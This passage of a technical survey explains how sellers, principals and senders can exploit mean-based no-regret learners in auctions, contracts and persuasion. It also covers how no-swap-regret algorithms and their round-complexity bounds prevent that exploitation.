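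At a value of 1/2, the first bid has a total of 250 at round 1,000. It then keeps losing 1/2 per round while the second bid gains 1/2, so the second bid overtakes it at round 1,250. By then the buyer has paid in 500 rounds, twice as many as at a value of 1/4. At a value of 1, the price never exceeds the value, so the first bid keeps its total of 750. No later bid has a free period long enough to catch up, and the buyer pays a price of 1 in 9,250 of the 10,000 rounds.

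Over the whole game, the buyer pays a price of 1 in a share of rounds roughly equal to its value. The value determines how long the buyer keeps using each bid after the price rises, so the seller does not have to ask for the value. Against a learner that follows its totals exactly, this schedule earns the seller about 0.46 per round, compared with 0.33 for the two-bid version and 0.25 for a fixed price.

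More bids with shorter free periods bring the revenue closer to 0.5. In general, for any $\varepsilon>0$, the seller can earn at least $(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{Val}\cdot T-o(T)$ from any mean-based buyer, where Val is the buyer's average value. The seller can fix the schedule before the first round without knowing how likely each value is, though a schedule that works for every distribution takes more bids.

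Braverman and colleagues argue that a buyer that keeps paying more than an item is worth is obviously irrational only to someone who knows the seller's price schedule. To a buyer that doesn't know the schedule, a run of high prices after hundreds of free items could be an anomaly that will soon pass.

### Buyers who never overbid

The seller's scheme works only if the buyer is willing to bid more than the item is worth to it. Overbidding never helps in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, or in most other common formats. A sensible buyer can therefore rule out such bids from the start and learn only among the remaining bids.

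The seller can still earn more than it would with the fixed price against a mean-based buyer of this kind by lowering the reserve price (the smallest bid it accepts) during the game. In the example, the winner pays its bid, and the reserve is 1/2 for the first 400 of 1,200 rounds and 1/4 for the remaining 800.

| Buyer's value | What it does | Average total payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | wins nothing for 400 rounds, then buys at 1/4 | 100 |
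| 1/2 | buys at 1/2 for 400 rounds, then at 1/4 | 100 |
| 1 | buys at 1/2 throughout | 150 |

The seller earns 350, or $7T/24$. (When the value is 1/2, the buyer gains nothing from winning at a price of 1/2, so the seller should charge very slightly less to make it bid.)

The profit comes from the buyer's behaviour when its value is 1. From round 401 it could win with a bid of 1/4 and gain 3/4 per round instead of 1/2. But it keeps bidding 1/2 because the lower bid would have won nothing in the first 400 rounds, and its total gain catches up only in the last round, when both totals reach 600. The buyer therefore pays an average of 1/2 per item when its value is 1, but gets the same number of items at an average of 1/3 when its value is 1/2. A rational buyer with a value of 1 would bid as it does when its value is 1/2.

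Braverman and colleagues turn this difference into an exact formula for the seller's best revenue. Let $q_i$ be the probability of value $v_i$, let $x_i$ be the share of rounds with that value in which the buyer gets the item, and let $u_i$ be its average net payoff in those rounds. The seller earns $\sum_i q_i(v_ix_i-u_i)$ per round. If the buyer can copy its behaviour at any lower value $v_j$, then

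$$u_i\ge (v_i-v_j)\,x_j+u_j.$$

A no-regret buyer only does as well as it would have done by placing one fixed bid throughout. Always bidding $v_j$ wins at least a share $x_j$ of the items at a price of at most $v_j$, so the guarantee is only

$$u_i\ge (v_i-v_j)\,x_j.$$

The weaker inequality allows the seller extra profit because it omits $u_j$. The highest revenue that satisfies this inequality with every $u_i \geq 0$ is an upper bound on what any seller can earn from a no-regret buyer that never overbids. If the buyer is mean-based, the seller can get arbitrarily close to this bound with falling reserve prices. In the example the bound is $7/24$ per round, so the schedule above is optimal.

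An example shows how much a buyer gains by refusing to overbid. Suppose values range from 1 to $H$, and the chance of a value of at least $v$ is $1/v$. The seller then earns 1 per round from any fixed price. With falling reserves, the seller earns an amount that grows like $\ln\ln H$, while the buyer's average value grows like $\ln H$. The seller's advantage over a fixed price therefore grows without limit as $H$ increases, but extremely slowly, and the buyer keeps most of the value when $H$ is large.

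### A buyer that holds the seller to the fixed price

In the auction with two bids, the buyer stopped bidding 1 after round 800 when its value was 1/4 but kept bidding 1 when its value was 1/2. Its total gain for a value of 1/2 was still 200 at that point, and it would have kept that gain if it had stopped then too. External regret does not count this mistake because it compares the buyer only with fixed bids, and "bid 1 until round 800, then bid 0" is not a fixed bid.

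Braverman and colleagues design a learner that does notice. It runs a separate no-regret algorithm for each value and gives each algorithm some extra options of the form "bid as I would if my value were $v_j$", one for every lower value. If the algorithm has no regret over this longer list of options, the buyer does at least as well as it would have by imitating itself at a lower value. With $p_i$ as its average payment at value $v_i$, this means that, up to an error that vanishes as $T$ grows,

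$$v_ix_i-p_i\ \ge\ v_ix_j-p_j\quad\text{whenever } v_j<v_i.$$

The buyer can also always bid 0, so $v_ix_i-p_i$ can't be much below zero.

The seller could instead offer a menu in a single round, where entry $j$ gives the item with probability $x_j$ for a payment of $p_j$. The inequality implies that a rational buyer with value $v_i$ would not prefer an entry intended for a lower value. If the buyer prefers an entry intended for a higher value, the seller can drop entries so that the buyer never pays less as a result. The menu then earns at least as much per round as the seller's long schedule did. By Myerson's theorem, the menu can't earn more than the best fixed price, so neither can the schedule, apart from a term that grows more slowly than $T$. This holds even if the seller adapts to the buyer's bids during the game.

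### Several buyers

With one buyer, the seller can hand over the item in every round without knowing what it is worth to the buyer. With several, the seller must give each item to whoever values it most in order to collect the full value, and can learn who that is only from the bids. Buyers with different values must therefore bid differently, but still end up paying what their items are worth to them.

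*Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) shows that a seller can achieve this with any number of mean-based buyers whose values come from the same distribution. The seller divides the game into phases and sets aside one bid for each value in each phase. In the first half of a phase, the seller runs a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Buyers do best with the bid set aside for their value, so that bid's total payoff rises. In the second half, the seller adds surcharges that use up the gains. Each value is assigned a different bid in the next phase, and setup phases at the start of the game arrange the total payoffs so that buyers switch bids on time.

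The seller's revenue comes arbitrarily close to the average highest value in each round. Cai and colleagues point out that no seller can do better against no-regret buyers, because a buyer whose losses grow linearly with the number of rounds would regret not having bid 0 throughout. They call their auction "fairly impractical" and present it as a benchmark. A falling reserve price is optimal against a single buyer that never overbids, but not always against several. Braverman and colleagues prove that the seller still can't beat the best one-round auction if every buyer uses a version of their modified learner.

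### Contracts that stop paying

An employer can exploit a learning worker with an even simpler plan. In *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, the optimizer is a principal who pays for results, and the learner is an agent who chooses how much effort to make. The principal can't observe the effort, only whether the project succeeds. The main results concern linear contracts, which pay the agent a fixed share of whatever the project brings in. The paper's example has three levels of effort, and success is worth 1:

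| Action | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 |

A rational agent chooses action 1 if its share is below 1/3, action 2 if its share is between 1/3 and 2/3, and action 3 if its share is above 2/3. The principal should therefore offer 1/3 or 2/3, plus a tiny amount to break the tie. At a share of 1/3, the principal keeps two thirds of a project that succeeds half the time. At 2/3, it keeps one third of a project that always succeeds. Either way it earns 1/3 per round, so the best fixed contract earns 400 over 1,200 rounds.

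Against a mean-based agent, the principal can instead offer slightly more than 2/3 for the first 600 rounds and nothing after that:

| Rounds | Agent's share | Agent plays | Totals at the end (actions 1, 2, 3) | Principal earns | Agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–600 | 2/3 | action 3 | 0, 100, 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 601–1,200 | 0 | action 2 | 0, 0, −200 | 300 | −100 |

Once the pay stops, action 3 loses 1/2 per round and immediately falls behind. Action 2 loses only 1/6 per round, so its total stays positive until the last round. The agent works without pay for half the game, and the principal earns 500, a quarter more than it could under the best fixed contract.

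This is a *free-fall* contract. A mean-based agent responds to the average share it has been offered so far. In the example, that average is 2/3 when the payments stop, 1/2 by round 800 and 1/3 by round 1,200. If there are more actions, the agent moves through them one at a time, from the most costly toward the least costly, while the principal keeps all the proceeds. The agent can't skip an action because the average share falls gradually and passes through the range in which each one looks best.

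The paper proves that some free-fall contract is optimal whenever the principal is limited to linear contracts, which covers every project that can only succeed or fail. To see why, suppose the principal still pays something while the agent's average share is falling. The principal could make the same payments earlier, just as the agent is about to switch to a lower-effort action. The average share at the end of that period would be the same, but the agent would have spent more of the period on the more productive action. Repeating this change moves all the pay to the beginning.

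The best plan starts at a share where the agent is indifferent between two actions, and it ends when the average share reaches such a point. The principal can find this plan by comparing every pair of these shares, but needs a good idea of when the game will end. In some settings, the agent also earns more than under the best fixed contract.

### Persuasion

In some settings the optimizer controls only information. A *sender* sees something about the world that a *receiver* does not, and sends a signal before the receiver acts. In the standard model, Bayesian persuasion, the receiver knows the sender's rule for choosing signals and responds rationally. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) replaces this receiver with one that learns from experience how to respond to each signal.

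Their example uses the learner's payoffs from the game in the previous section, but replaces Top and Bottom with two equally likely states of the world, A and B. The sender gains 2 if the receiver plays Right in state B, loses 2 if the receiver plays Mid or Right in state A, and gets 0 otherwise. The sender can't average more than 0 against a rational receiver.

Unlike the optimizer in the earlier game, the sender can't choose between A and B. But a learning receiver keeps separate totals for each signal, and the sender can choose which states go into each record. Over 2,000 rounds, it could use three signals:

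| Signal | First 1,000 rounds | Last 1,000 rounds | Receiver plays | Sender earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | in state A | in state B | Left, then Right | about 900 |
| 2 | in state B | not used | Mid | 0 |
| 3 | not used | in state A | Left | 0 |

The record for signal 1 contains about 500 rounds of A followed by about 500 rounds of B, which reproduces the profitable run of Top and then Bottom. The sender averages 0.45 per round with $e=0.1$, and close to 1/2 when $e$ is very small. (Lin and Chen describe a version with two signals, which reuses signal 2 for state A in the second half. With these payoffs, the receiver would keep answering signal 2 with Mid, and the losses would cancel the gain, so the third signal is necessary.)

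Lin and Chen also prove guarantees for a broad class of problems that includes persuasion, contracts and ordinary two-player games, as long as the learner has no private information:

- Against any no-regret learner, the optimizer can earn at least the Stackelberg value minus a term proportional to the square root of the learner's regret per round.
- Against a no-swap-regret learner, it can earn at most the Stackelberg value plus a term proportional to the learner's swap regret per round.

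The square root appears because a learner that loses only $\delta$ per round on average may be making a mistake with probability $\sqrt{\delta}$ and losing $\sqrt{\delta}$ each time. Each mistake can reduce the optimizer's payoff by a fixed amount. If $\delta$ is 0.0001, for example, the learner makes such mistakes in 1% of rounds, so the optimizer can lose far more than the learner does.

### Bidding against a learner

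The optimizer in an auction may also be a rival bidder. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (Rubinstein and Zhao, 2024) studies two bidders who compete for one item in each round. The higher bidder wins and pays their own bid, a format that has become common in online advertising.

If the learner's value is the same in every round and the rival knows it, no strategy earns the rival more than the Stackelberg value by an amount that grows linearly with the number of rounds, even against a mean-based learner. A learning algorithm that can be manipulated in some games can therefore be safe in others. But Rubinstein and Zhao prove that in some auctions where the learner's value varies and only the learner sees it, a single strategy earns the rival much more than the Stackelberg value against every mean-based learner.

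Other bidding algorithms offer more protection. In *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, Kumar, Schneider and Sivan (2024) analyse bidders that use gradient ascent, which adjusts bids in small steps in whichever direction would have raised the payoff. They prove that a strategic seller can't earn more from such a bidder, on average, than the best one-round mechanism would.

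### Do real bidders behave like no-regret learners?

Hartline reports a good deal of evidence that regular bidders in online advertising auctions don't play an equilibrium of the one-round auction. Their bids tend to cycle and appear to come from algorithms. Testing whether these bidders have low regret requires knowing what a click is worth to them, which advertisers don't reveal. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) estimates the value and the regret together.

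Consider an invented advertiser who wins 50 clicks a day for $40. The analyst replays the same auctions with other bids and finds that a higher fixed bid would have won 80 clicks for $85, while a lower one would have won 30 clicks for $18. If a click is worth $v$ dollars, the advertiser has no regret about the higher bid as long as

$$50v-40\ \ge\ 80v-85,$$

which means that $v$ is at most 1.50. The same comparison with the lower bid requires $v$ to be at least 1.10. Any value between $1.10 and $1.50 therefore makes the advertiser's bidding free of regret, at least against these two alternatives.

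Sometimes no value satisfies both limits. If the lower bid would have won its 30 clicks for only $8, then $v$ would have to be at least 1.60, but it can be at most 1.50. The analyst can then look for the value that minimizes regret, which here is $1.54, with a regret of $1.20 a day.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied their method to bidding data from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. According to Braverman and colleagues' summary, most bidders have some value per click at which their behaviour satisfies the no-regret guarantee. Hartline describes later tests of the same approach. Nisan and Noti (2017) assumed that values with lower regret are more likely, and their method predicted people's behaviour in several experiments better than classical models did. Noti and Syrgkanis (2021) used regret-based methods to predict bids in online advertising auctions, and these methods predicted better than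 standard econometric ones when conditions changed, such as the supply of advertising space.

This is reasonable support for treating bidders as no-regret learners, but it is little evidence of whether anyone could exploit them. The auctions above require mean-based buyers, and a no-swap-regret learner or a rational bidder in a stable market would also have low regret. Cai and colleagues stress that the Bing study makes no claim about which algorithm the bidders use. The study's method can also understate bidders' regret, since it looks for the value that makes their regret smallest.

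A regret test also cannot show whether a seller is already exploiting a bidder. The buyer in the two-bid auction has zero regret at every value, even while it pays double or four times what the item is worth. An investigator would also have to look at the seller's prices over time. Search engines rarely publish how they set reserve prices, and Braverman and colleagues mention only anecdotal evidence that the reserve changes over time when an advertiser is the sole bidder for a keyword. A seller would need to change its prices to exploit a learner, but it might also change them because demand had changed.

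## How no-swap-regret learning blocks the manipulation

In the three-action game, playing Top and then Bottom would fail against a learner that kept, for each action, a separate record of the rounds in which it played that action. Blum and Mansour, in *From External to Internal Regret*, show how to build such a learner from any no-regret algorithm.

### One copy for each action

The learner runs $N$ copies of a no-regret algorithm such as multiplicative weights, one for each of its $N$ actions. Copy $i$ covers the rounds in which the learner plays action $i$, and it looks for a better action to play in those rounds. Each round has four steps:

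1. Every copy $i$ proposes a probability distribution $q_i$ over all the actions.
2. The learner finds a distribution $p$ that satisfies $p(j)=\sum_i p(i)\,q_i(j)$ for every action $j$.
3. The learner draws its action from $p$ and then sees what every action paid.
4. If action $b$ paid $r(b)$, the learner credits copy $i$ with a payoff of $p(i)\,r(b)$ for $b$, and the copy updates its weights accordingly.

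The equation in step 2 means that drawing an action from $p$ is equivalent to picking copy $i$ with probability $p(i)$ and drawing from that copy's proposal. The chance of playing action $i$ therefore always equals the chance of handing the decision to copy $i$. The proposals define a Markov chain, a process that moves at random from action to action, and $p$ is a distribution that one more move leaves unchanged. Such a distribution always exists.

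Here is one round with two actions, in which action 1 pays 0.3 and action 2 pays 0.9:

| | Proposal (action 1, action 2) | Probability $p(i)$ | Credited payoffs | Expected payoff of its proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 2/3 | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.32 |
| Copy 2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1/3 | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.18 |

The probabilities solve the equation because $0.7\times\tfrac23+0.6\times\tfrac13=\tfrac23$. The learner's expected payoff is $\tfrac23\times0.3+\tfrac13\times0.9=0.5$, which equals the sum of the two copies' expected payoffs. If both copies use multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 1, copy 1 next proposes (0.64, 0.36) and copy 2 proposes (0.57, 0.43). Copy 1 moves further because it received twice as much credit. The learner's probability of playing action 1 falls from 0.67 to 0.61.

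The regret bound follows from adding up the copies. If each copy has external regret of at most $R$ on the payoffs credited to it, then for any substitute $\pi(i)$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(i)\sum_b q_{i,t}(b)\,r_t(b)\ \ge\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(i)\,r_t(\pi(i))-R.$$

When we sum over all the copies, the left side is the learner's expected total, by the equation in step 2. The right side is what the learner would have earned by replacing every action $i$ with $\pi(i)$, minus $NR$. Swap regret is therefore at most $NR$.

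With multiplicative weights, this gives a bound of $2N\sqrt{T\ln N}$ for payoffs between 0 and 1. But the copies share one stream of payoffs, so they can't all incur as much regret as they would in a full game. Hartline notes that the bound improves to $2\sqrt{TN\ln N}$ if each copy adjusts its learning rate to the payoffs it receives. For three actions and a million rounds, the improved bound is about 3,600, compared with about 2,100 for the external regret of plain multiplicative weights.

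### The three-action game again

In the three-action game, each round of Top adds 0.1, −1 and 0 to the totals of Left, Mid and Right, and each round of Bottom adds −1, 1 and 0. The optimizer again plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. For simplicity, we assume each of the three copies proposes the action with the highest total in its own record.

In round 1 the records are empty and the learner plays each action with probability 1/3. After that round all three copies propose Left. The learner plays Left, and only the Left copy receives any further payoffs until round 551:

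| Rounds | Left copy proposes | Mid copy proposes | Right copy proposes | Learner plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–550 | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| 551 | Right | Left | Left | Left or Right, 1/2 each |
| 552 | Right | Left | Mid | each action with probability 1/3 |
| 553–1,000 | Right | Mid | Mid | Mid |

(The Mid copy has a tie to break in round 553, which could delay the last step by a round.)

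By round 551 the Left copy has lost its preference for Left, just as the mean-based learner did. But the Right copy's record contains only a third of one round of Top, so Mid trails by 0.33 in that record. Half a round of Bottom is enough to put Mid ahead, and the Right copy proposes Mid from then on. Mid's total over the whole game so far is still about −450, so a mean-based learner would avoid Mid until the end.

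The optimizer now loses 2 in each of the last 448 rounds. It loses nearly 900 in total with the same plan that earned it 900 against the mean-based learner, and the no-swap-regret learner finishes with about 447 instead of 0.

Copies that always follow the leader aren't guaranteed to have low regret. No-regret copies react more gradually and give Right some probability during the first half, so the Right copy's record includes more of Top, and Mid has a larger deficit to overcome. Knowing how much an optimizer could gain from such delays, or from a cleverer plan, requires a bound that covers every plan.

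### Why the optimizer's average falls to the Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues first proved such a bound, and Hartline gives a version with an explicit rate. Both group the rounds by the learner's action. For each action $b$, let $\beta_b$ be its share of the rounds, and let $\alpha_b$ be the optimizer's average mixture in those rounds. Let $\rho_b$ be how much more per round the learner would have earned there with the best single substitute. Weighted by the size of the groups, these amounts add up to the swap regret per round:

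$$\sum_b \beta_b\,\rho_b=\frac{\mathrm{SwapReg}(T)}{T}.$$

Within a group the learner's action never changes, so the optimizer earns the same as if it had played $\alpha_b$ in every round of the group. The learner's action $b$ is within $\rho_b$ of a best response to that mixture. Now let $V(b,\rho)$ be the most the optimizer can earn against $b$ with any mixture to which $b$ is within $\rho$ of a best response. The optimizer's average payoff over the game is then

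$$\sum_b \beta_b\,u_O(\alpha_b,b)\ \le\ \sum_b\beta_b\,V(b,\rho_b).$$

If every $\rho_b$ were zero, each $b$ would be an exact best response to the mixture in its group. By the definition of the Stackelberg value $V$, the optimizer could then earn at most $V$ in each group, and so at most $V$ overall.

It remains to show that small mistakes by the learner add only a little. Finding $V(b,\rho)$ is a linear program in which $\rho$ sets how far the best-response condition is relaxed. As $\rho$ grows, the solution therefore traces a graph made of finitely many straight pieces. The graph starts at or below $V$ and has no infinitely steep piece, so some constant $C$ satisfies $V(b,\rho)\le V+C\rho$ for every action. (If $b$ is never a best response, the graph starts only at some positive $\rho$, and a large enough $C$ still covers it.) Substituting this into the sum gives

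$$\text{optimizer's average payoff}\ \le\ V+C\,\frac{\mathrm{SwapReg}(T)}{T}.$$

The constant depends on the game but not on the number of rounds. As the learner's swap regret per round goes to zero, no plan can keep the optimizer's average above $V$ by a fixed margin. If the learner randomizes, the same proof works with each round weighted by the probability that the learner plays $b$.

In the three-action game, $C$ is 2. If the optimizer plays Bottom with probability $q$, the learner's expected payoff is $2q-1$ from Mid and 0 from Right, so Right is within $\rho$ of a best response only if $2q-1\le\rho$. The optimizer earns $4q-2$ against Right, so under that condition it earns at most $2\rho$. It can't earn anything from the learner's other two actions. The original run meets the bound exactly, since the optimizer earned 900, twice the mean-based learner's swap regret of 450.

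Combining $C=2$ with Hartline's regret bound, doubled because payoffs in this game range from −1 to 1, gives a cap for games of different lengths:

| Rounds | Half-and-half plan against multiplicative weights | Cap on any plan against the Blum–Mansour learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.87 | 0.015 |

The guarantee doesn't help at 1,000 rounds, because the cap is higher than what the optimizer gets from the unprotected learner. It removes nearly all of the gain at a million rounds.

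### When protection comes slowly

The constant can be much larger than 2. Hartline gives a game with two actions each, where $e$ is a small positive number and the optimizer again chooses the row:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 0, $e$ |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The optimizer earns something only when it plays Up and the learner plays Left. A learner that best-responds will choose Right if there is any chance of Up, so the Stackelberg value is 0. But a learner that tolerates a regret of $\rho$ per round, with $\rho$ no larger than $e$, might keep playing Left while the optimizer plays Up with probability $\rho/e$. The optimizer then earns $\rho/e$ per round, so $C$ is $1/e$.

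Suppose $e$ is 0.01, the optimizer plays Up in every round, and the learner uses multiplicative weights with the standard learning rate. (With only two actions, low external regret already implies low swap regret, so the learner doesn't need separate copies.) Over 10,000 rounds, the optimizer averages about 0.40 per round. Over a million rounds, it still averages 0.08 per round, or about 83,000 in total, while the learner gives up only about 830 in total. The learner is slow to leave Left because it has so little to gain.

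In any one game, $C$ is fixed and the optimizer's advantage eventually disappears, so the learner is not manipulable in Hartline's sense. However, no fixed number of rounds is enough for every game, because $e$ can be arbitrarily small. The same factor of $1/e$ appears in a result of Blum and Mansour. If one action always earns at least $e$ less than another, a learner with swap regret $R$ plays the worse action in at most a fraction $R/(eT)$ of the rounds.

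### Why a learner needs low swap regret

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, prove that only no-swap-regret learners are safe in every game. If a learner has swap regret $R$ on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an optimizer earns at least $R/2$ more than the Stackelberg value over the $T$ rounds.

They build the game from the bad sequence itself. Let $r_t(b)$, between −1 and 1, be the payoff of action $b$ in round $t$ of that sequence, and let $\pi$ be the substitution that shows the learner's regret. The optimizer gets one action for each round. If it plays action $t$ and the learner plays $b$, the payoffs are

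$$u_L(t,b)=r_t(b),\qquad u_O(t,b)=\tfrac12\bigl(r_t(\pi(b))-r_t(b)\bigr).$$

The optimizer reproduces the bad sequence by playing action 1 in round 1, action 2 in round 2, and so on. The learner makes the same mistakes as before, and the optimizer gains half of what the learner loses from each mistake, for a total of $R/2$.

If the optimizer plays a fixed mixture in this game and $b$ is a best response to it, then $\pi(b)$ can't give the learner a higher payoff than $b$, so the optimizer's average payoff is at most 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore at most 0.

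The half-and-half run provides an example. It contains only two kinds of round, so the optimizer needs only two actions. The mean-based learner's swap regret of 450 came from playing Right when it should have played Mid, so $\pi$ replaces Right with Mid and leaves the rest alone. The recipe then produces this game:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | 0, −1 | −1/2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 0 |

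This game is nearly the same as that of Deng and colleagues, except that the optimizer's payoffs are divided by four and Mid no longer hurts the optimizer. The optimizer earns 1/2 in each of the 450 rounds where Bottom is played against Right, for a total of 225, half the swap regret.

A game with one optimizer action per round would generally have to change as the number of rounds grew. Mansour and colleagues avoid this by giving the optimizer $2^N$ actions, one for each way of assigning a payoff of 1 or −1 to each of the learner's $N$ actions. Any list of payoffs between −1 and 1 is a weighted average of lists of 1s and −1s, so the optimizer can reproduce any round by mixing these actions. The game now depends only on the substitution $\pi$, and there are finitely many substitutions. So if a learner's swap regret keeps growing in proportion to $T$, a single game exposes it at infinitely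 many values of $T$.

In ordinary two-player games, a learner is immune to manipulation by any optimizer if and only if it has no swap regret. Games in which the learner has private information need a stronger condition. The argument that no swap regret is necessary uses optimizer payoffs tailored to the learner's weakness, and a real counterpart may have quite different payoffs. A learner that will play only one known game may therefore be safe even with high swap regret, as a mean-based bidder with a fixed, known value is in a first-price auction.

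### The cost of many actions

Low swap regret takes many rounds to reach when the learner has many actions. With $N$ actions, multiplicative weights needs about $4\ln N/\delta^2$ rounds to bring external regret down to $\delta$ per round. The Blum–Mansour construction needs about $N$ times as many to do the same for swap regret. With a million actions and $\delta=0.1$, that means roughly 5,500 rounds for external regret and 5.5 billion for swap regret. A learner whose actions are complete plans for just 20 yes-or-no decisions already has slightly more than a million actions.

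Blum and Mansour proved that a learner can't avoid this kind of dependence on $N$ if regret counts the actions it actually draws. In the simplest version of their proof, the adversary gives an action a low payoff once the learner has played it, and sets the payoffs of many of the unused actions by coin flips. Whenever the learner tries a new action, there is a good chance that some unused action had a higher payoff in that round. The learner therefore needs a number of rounds at least proportional to $N$. They left open whether a learner could do better if regret counted its probabilities instead of its draws, a looser standard that is still enough to cap the optimizer's expected payoff.

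Two teams answered the question independently: Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023), in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, and Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*. For any fixed $\delta$, a number of rounds that grows only as a power of $\ln N$ is enough for the learner. Dagan and colleagues give this number as $(\ln N/\delta^2)^{O(1/\delta)}$, where $O(1/\delta)$ means at most some constant times $1/\delta$.

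Their learner runs a no-regret algorithm at several speeds at once. With three levels and a million rounds, the schedule looks like this:

| Level | Updates its proposal | Starts afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | every 10,000 rounds | never |
| Medium | every 100 rounds | every 10,000 rounds |
| Fast | every round | every 100 rounds |

Each update uses the average payoffs since the last one, and the learner follows each level's current proposal with probability 1/3.

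Let $S_0$ be the average payoff of the best fixed action over the whole game. Let $S_1$ be the average from picking the best action separately for each block of 10,000 rounds, $S_2$ the same for blocks of 100, and $S_3$ for single rounds. Each run of the algorithm makes 100 updates and ends with external regret of at most some $x$ per round. So the slow level earns at least $S_0-x$, the medium level at least $S_1-x$ and the fast level at least $S_2-x$.

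The slow level's proposal stays the same throughout each block of 10,000 rounds, so substituting other actions couldn't have raised its earnings above $S_1$. By the same reasoning, $S_2$ limits the medium level and $S_3$ limits the fast level. The learner's swap regret per round is therefore at most

$$\tfrac13\bigl[(S_1-S_0+x)+(S_2-S_1+x)+(S_3-S_2+x)\bigr]=x+\tfrac13(S_3-S_0)\le x+\tfrac13.$$

With $d$ levels the bound is $x+1/d$. The number of actions affects only $x$, and only through its logarithm.

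Every extra level multiplies the length of the game. A regret of 0.1 takes more than ten levels, and with a million actions the new construction then needs over $10^{60}$ rounds by this formula, so the older construction needs far fewer. The new construction is better when there are extremely many actions and the regret target is loose. With 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and a target of 0.5, it needs about $10^{15}$ rounds, while the Blum–Mansour bound exceeds $10^{300}$. If an efficient no-regret algorithm exists for a huge but structured set of actions, the new learner needs about as much computation per round as that algorithm.

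Both teams also proved that no learner can do much better. Dagan and colleagues showed that a learner needs a number of rounds that is either close to $N/\delta^2$ or exponential in a power of $1/\delta$. Their adversary arranges the actions in a binary tree and visits its leaves from left to right. In each round, one action on the path from the root to the current leaf gives a reward of 1, and actions further down the path are more likely to be the rewarded one. Whichever action the learner picks on the path, the next one down would have been slightly better. Halfway through an action's time on the path, the adversary may replace it with a new one, so the learner can't count on making up the loss later.

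Peng and Rubinstein show that when $N$ is far larger than $T$, an adversary can force total swap regret of order $T/\log T$. By the construction of Mansour and colleagues, there is then a game in which an optimizer gains half that much over the Stackelberg value. This isn't manipulation in the formal sense, because the gain per round shrinks to zero, but it does so extremely slowly. *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games* (2026) gives a similar upper bound, proportional to $\log\log(NT)/\log T$ per round. For a million actions, that expression is about 0.24 after a million rounds and still 0.13 after a trillion.

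Very large action sets can be just as hard for a learner when they have structure as when they don't. *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) shows this for the plans available in a game with several moves, however much computing power the learner has. In *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) prove a similar barrier for learners that choose $d$ continuous quantities at once. Such a learner may need a number of rounds exponential in $d$ to get its swap regret per round down to a level that shrinks as a power of $1/d$.

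Swap regret is easier to limit when the problem has more favourable structure. When the learner picks a single number and its losses are convex, meaning that they never curve downward, *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) achieves swap regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, even though the learner has infinitely many options. *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025) considers a learner that has a huge number $N$ of actions, only $r$ of which matter, and isn't told which ones. Its algorithm starts with a small set of candidates, adds to it as the game goes on and runs a no-swap-regret learner on the current set. Swap regret then grows like $\sqrt{T r^3\log r}$, which doesn't depend on $N$.

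## Resistance in games with private information or several moves

A no-swap-regret learner keeps a separate record for each of its actions. In bargaining, auctions and poker, it is less obvious what should count as an action, because each player chooses a whole plan for every situation that might come up. A bidder needs a bid for every value it might place on the item, a negotiator a reply to every offer, and a poker player a move for every hand and every sequence of bets.

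Learning separately in each situation is not enough to prevent exploitation, as Mansour and colleagues show with a small sale. The buyer's value is 1/4 or 1/2, with equal probability, and the seller charges either 0 or 1. The buyer runs one no-swap-regret algorithm for each value. The seller can still profit by using the schedule from the two-bid auction, giving the item away for 600 rounds and then charging 1 for 600. The seller again earns 400, compared with 300 from the best fixed strategy.

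Neither of the buyer's algorithms has any swap regret, because the buyer again breaks even at both values and would only have lost by buying more often. The mistake becomes visible only in whole plans. In the last 400 rounds the buyer's plan was "buy only when the value is 1/2", the price was always 1, and "never buy" would have saved it 100. (The separate algorithms still give some protection. They hold the seller to what it could earn if it saw the buyer's value, which is 450 here.)

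One remedy is to treat every plan as an action and run a no-swap-regret learner on the plans. This works, but ten possible values and ten possible bids give ten billion plans. A mixed plan can be summarized with only 100 numbers, the probability of each bid at each value. However, these numbers don't determine the probability of each whole plan, which is needed to calculate swap regret.

### One mixed plan, several splits

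Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, use a square to explain the problem. Suppose the learner says yes or no in each of two situations. Its mixed plan is a point $(x_1,x_2)$ in the square, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the probabilities of a yes in situations 1 and 2. The four corners are the pure plans. The centre, (1/2, 1/2), is an even mixture of "always no" and "always yes", but also of "yes only in situation 1" and "yes only in situation 2". A counterpart who meets the learner in one situation per round can't tell these mixtures apart. This ambiguity doesn't occur in a simple table of actions, where a mixture of actions splits in only one way.

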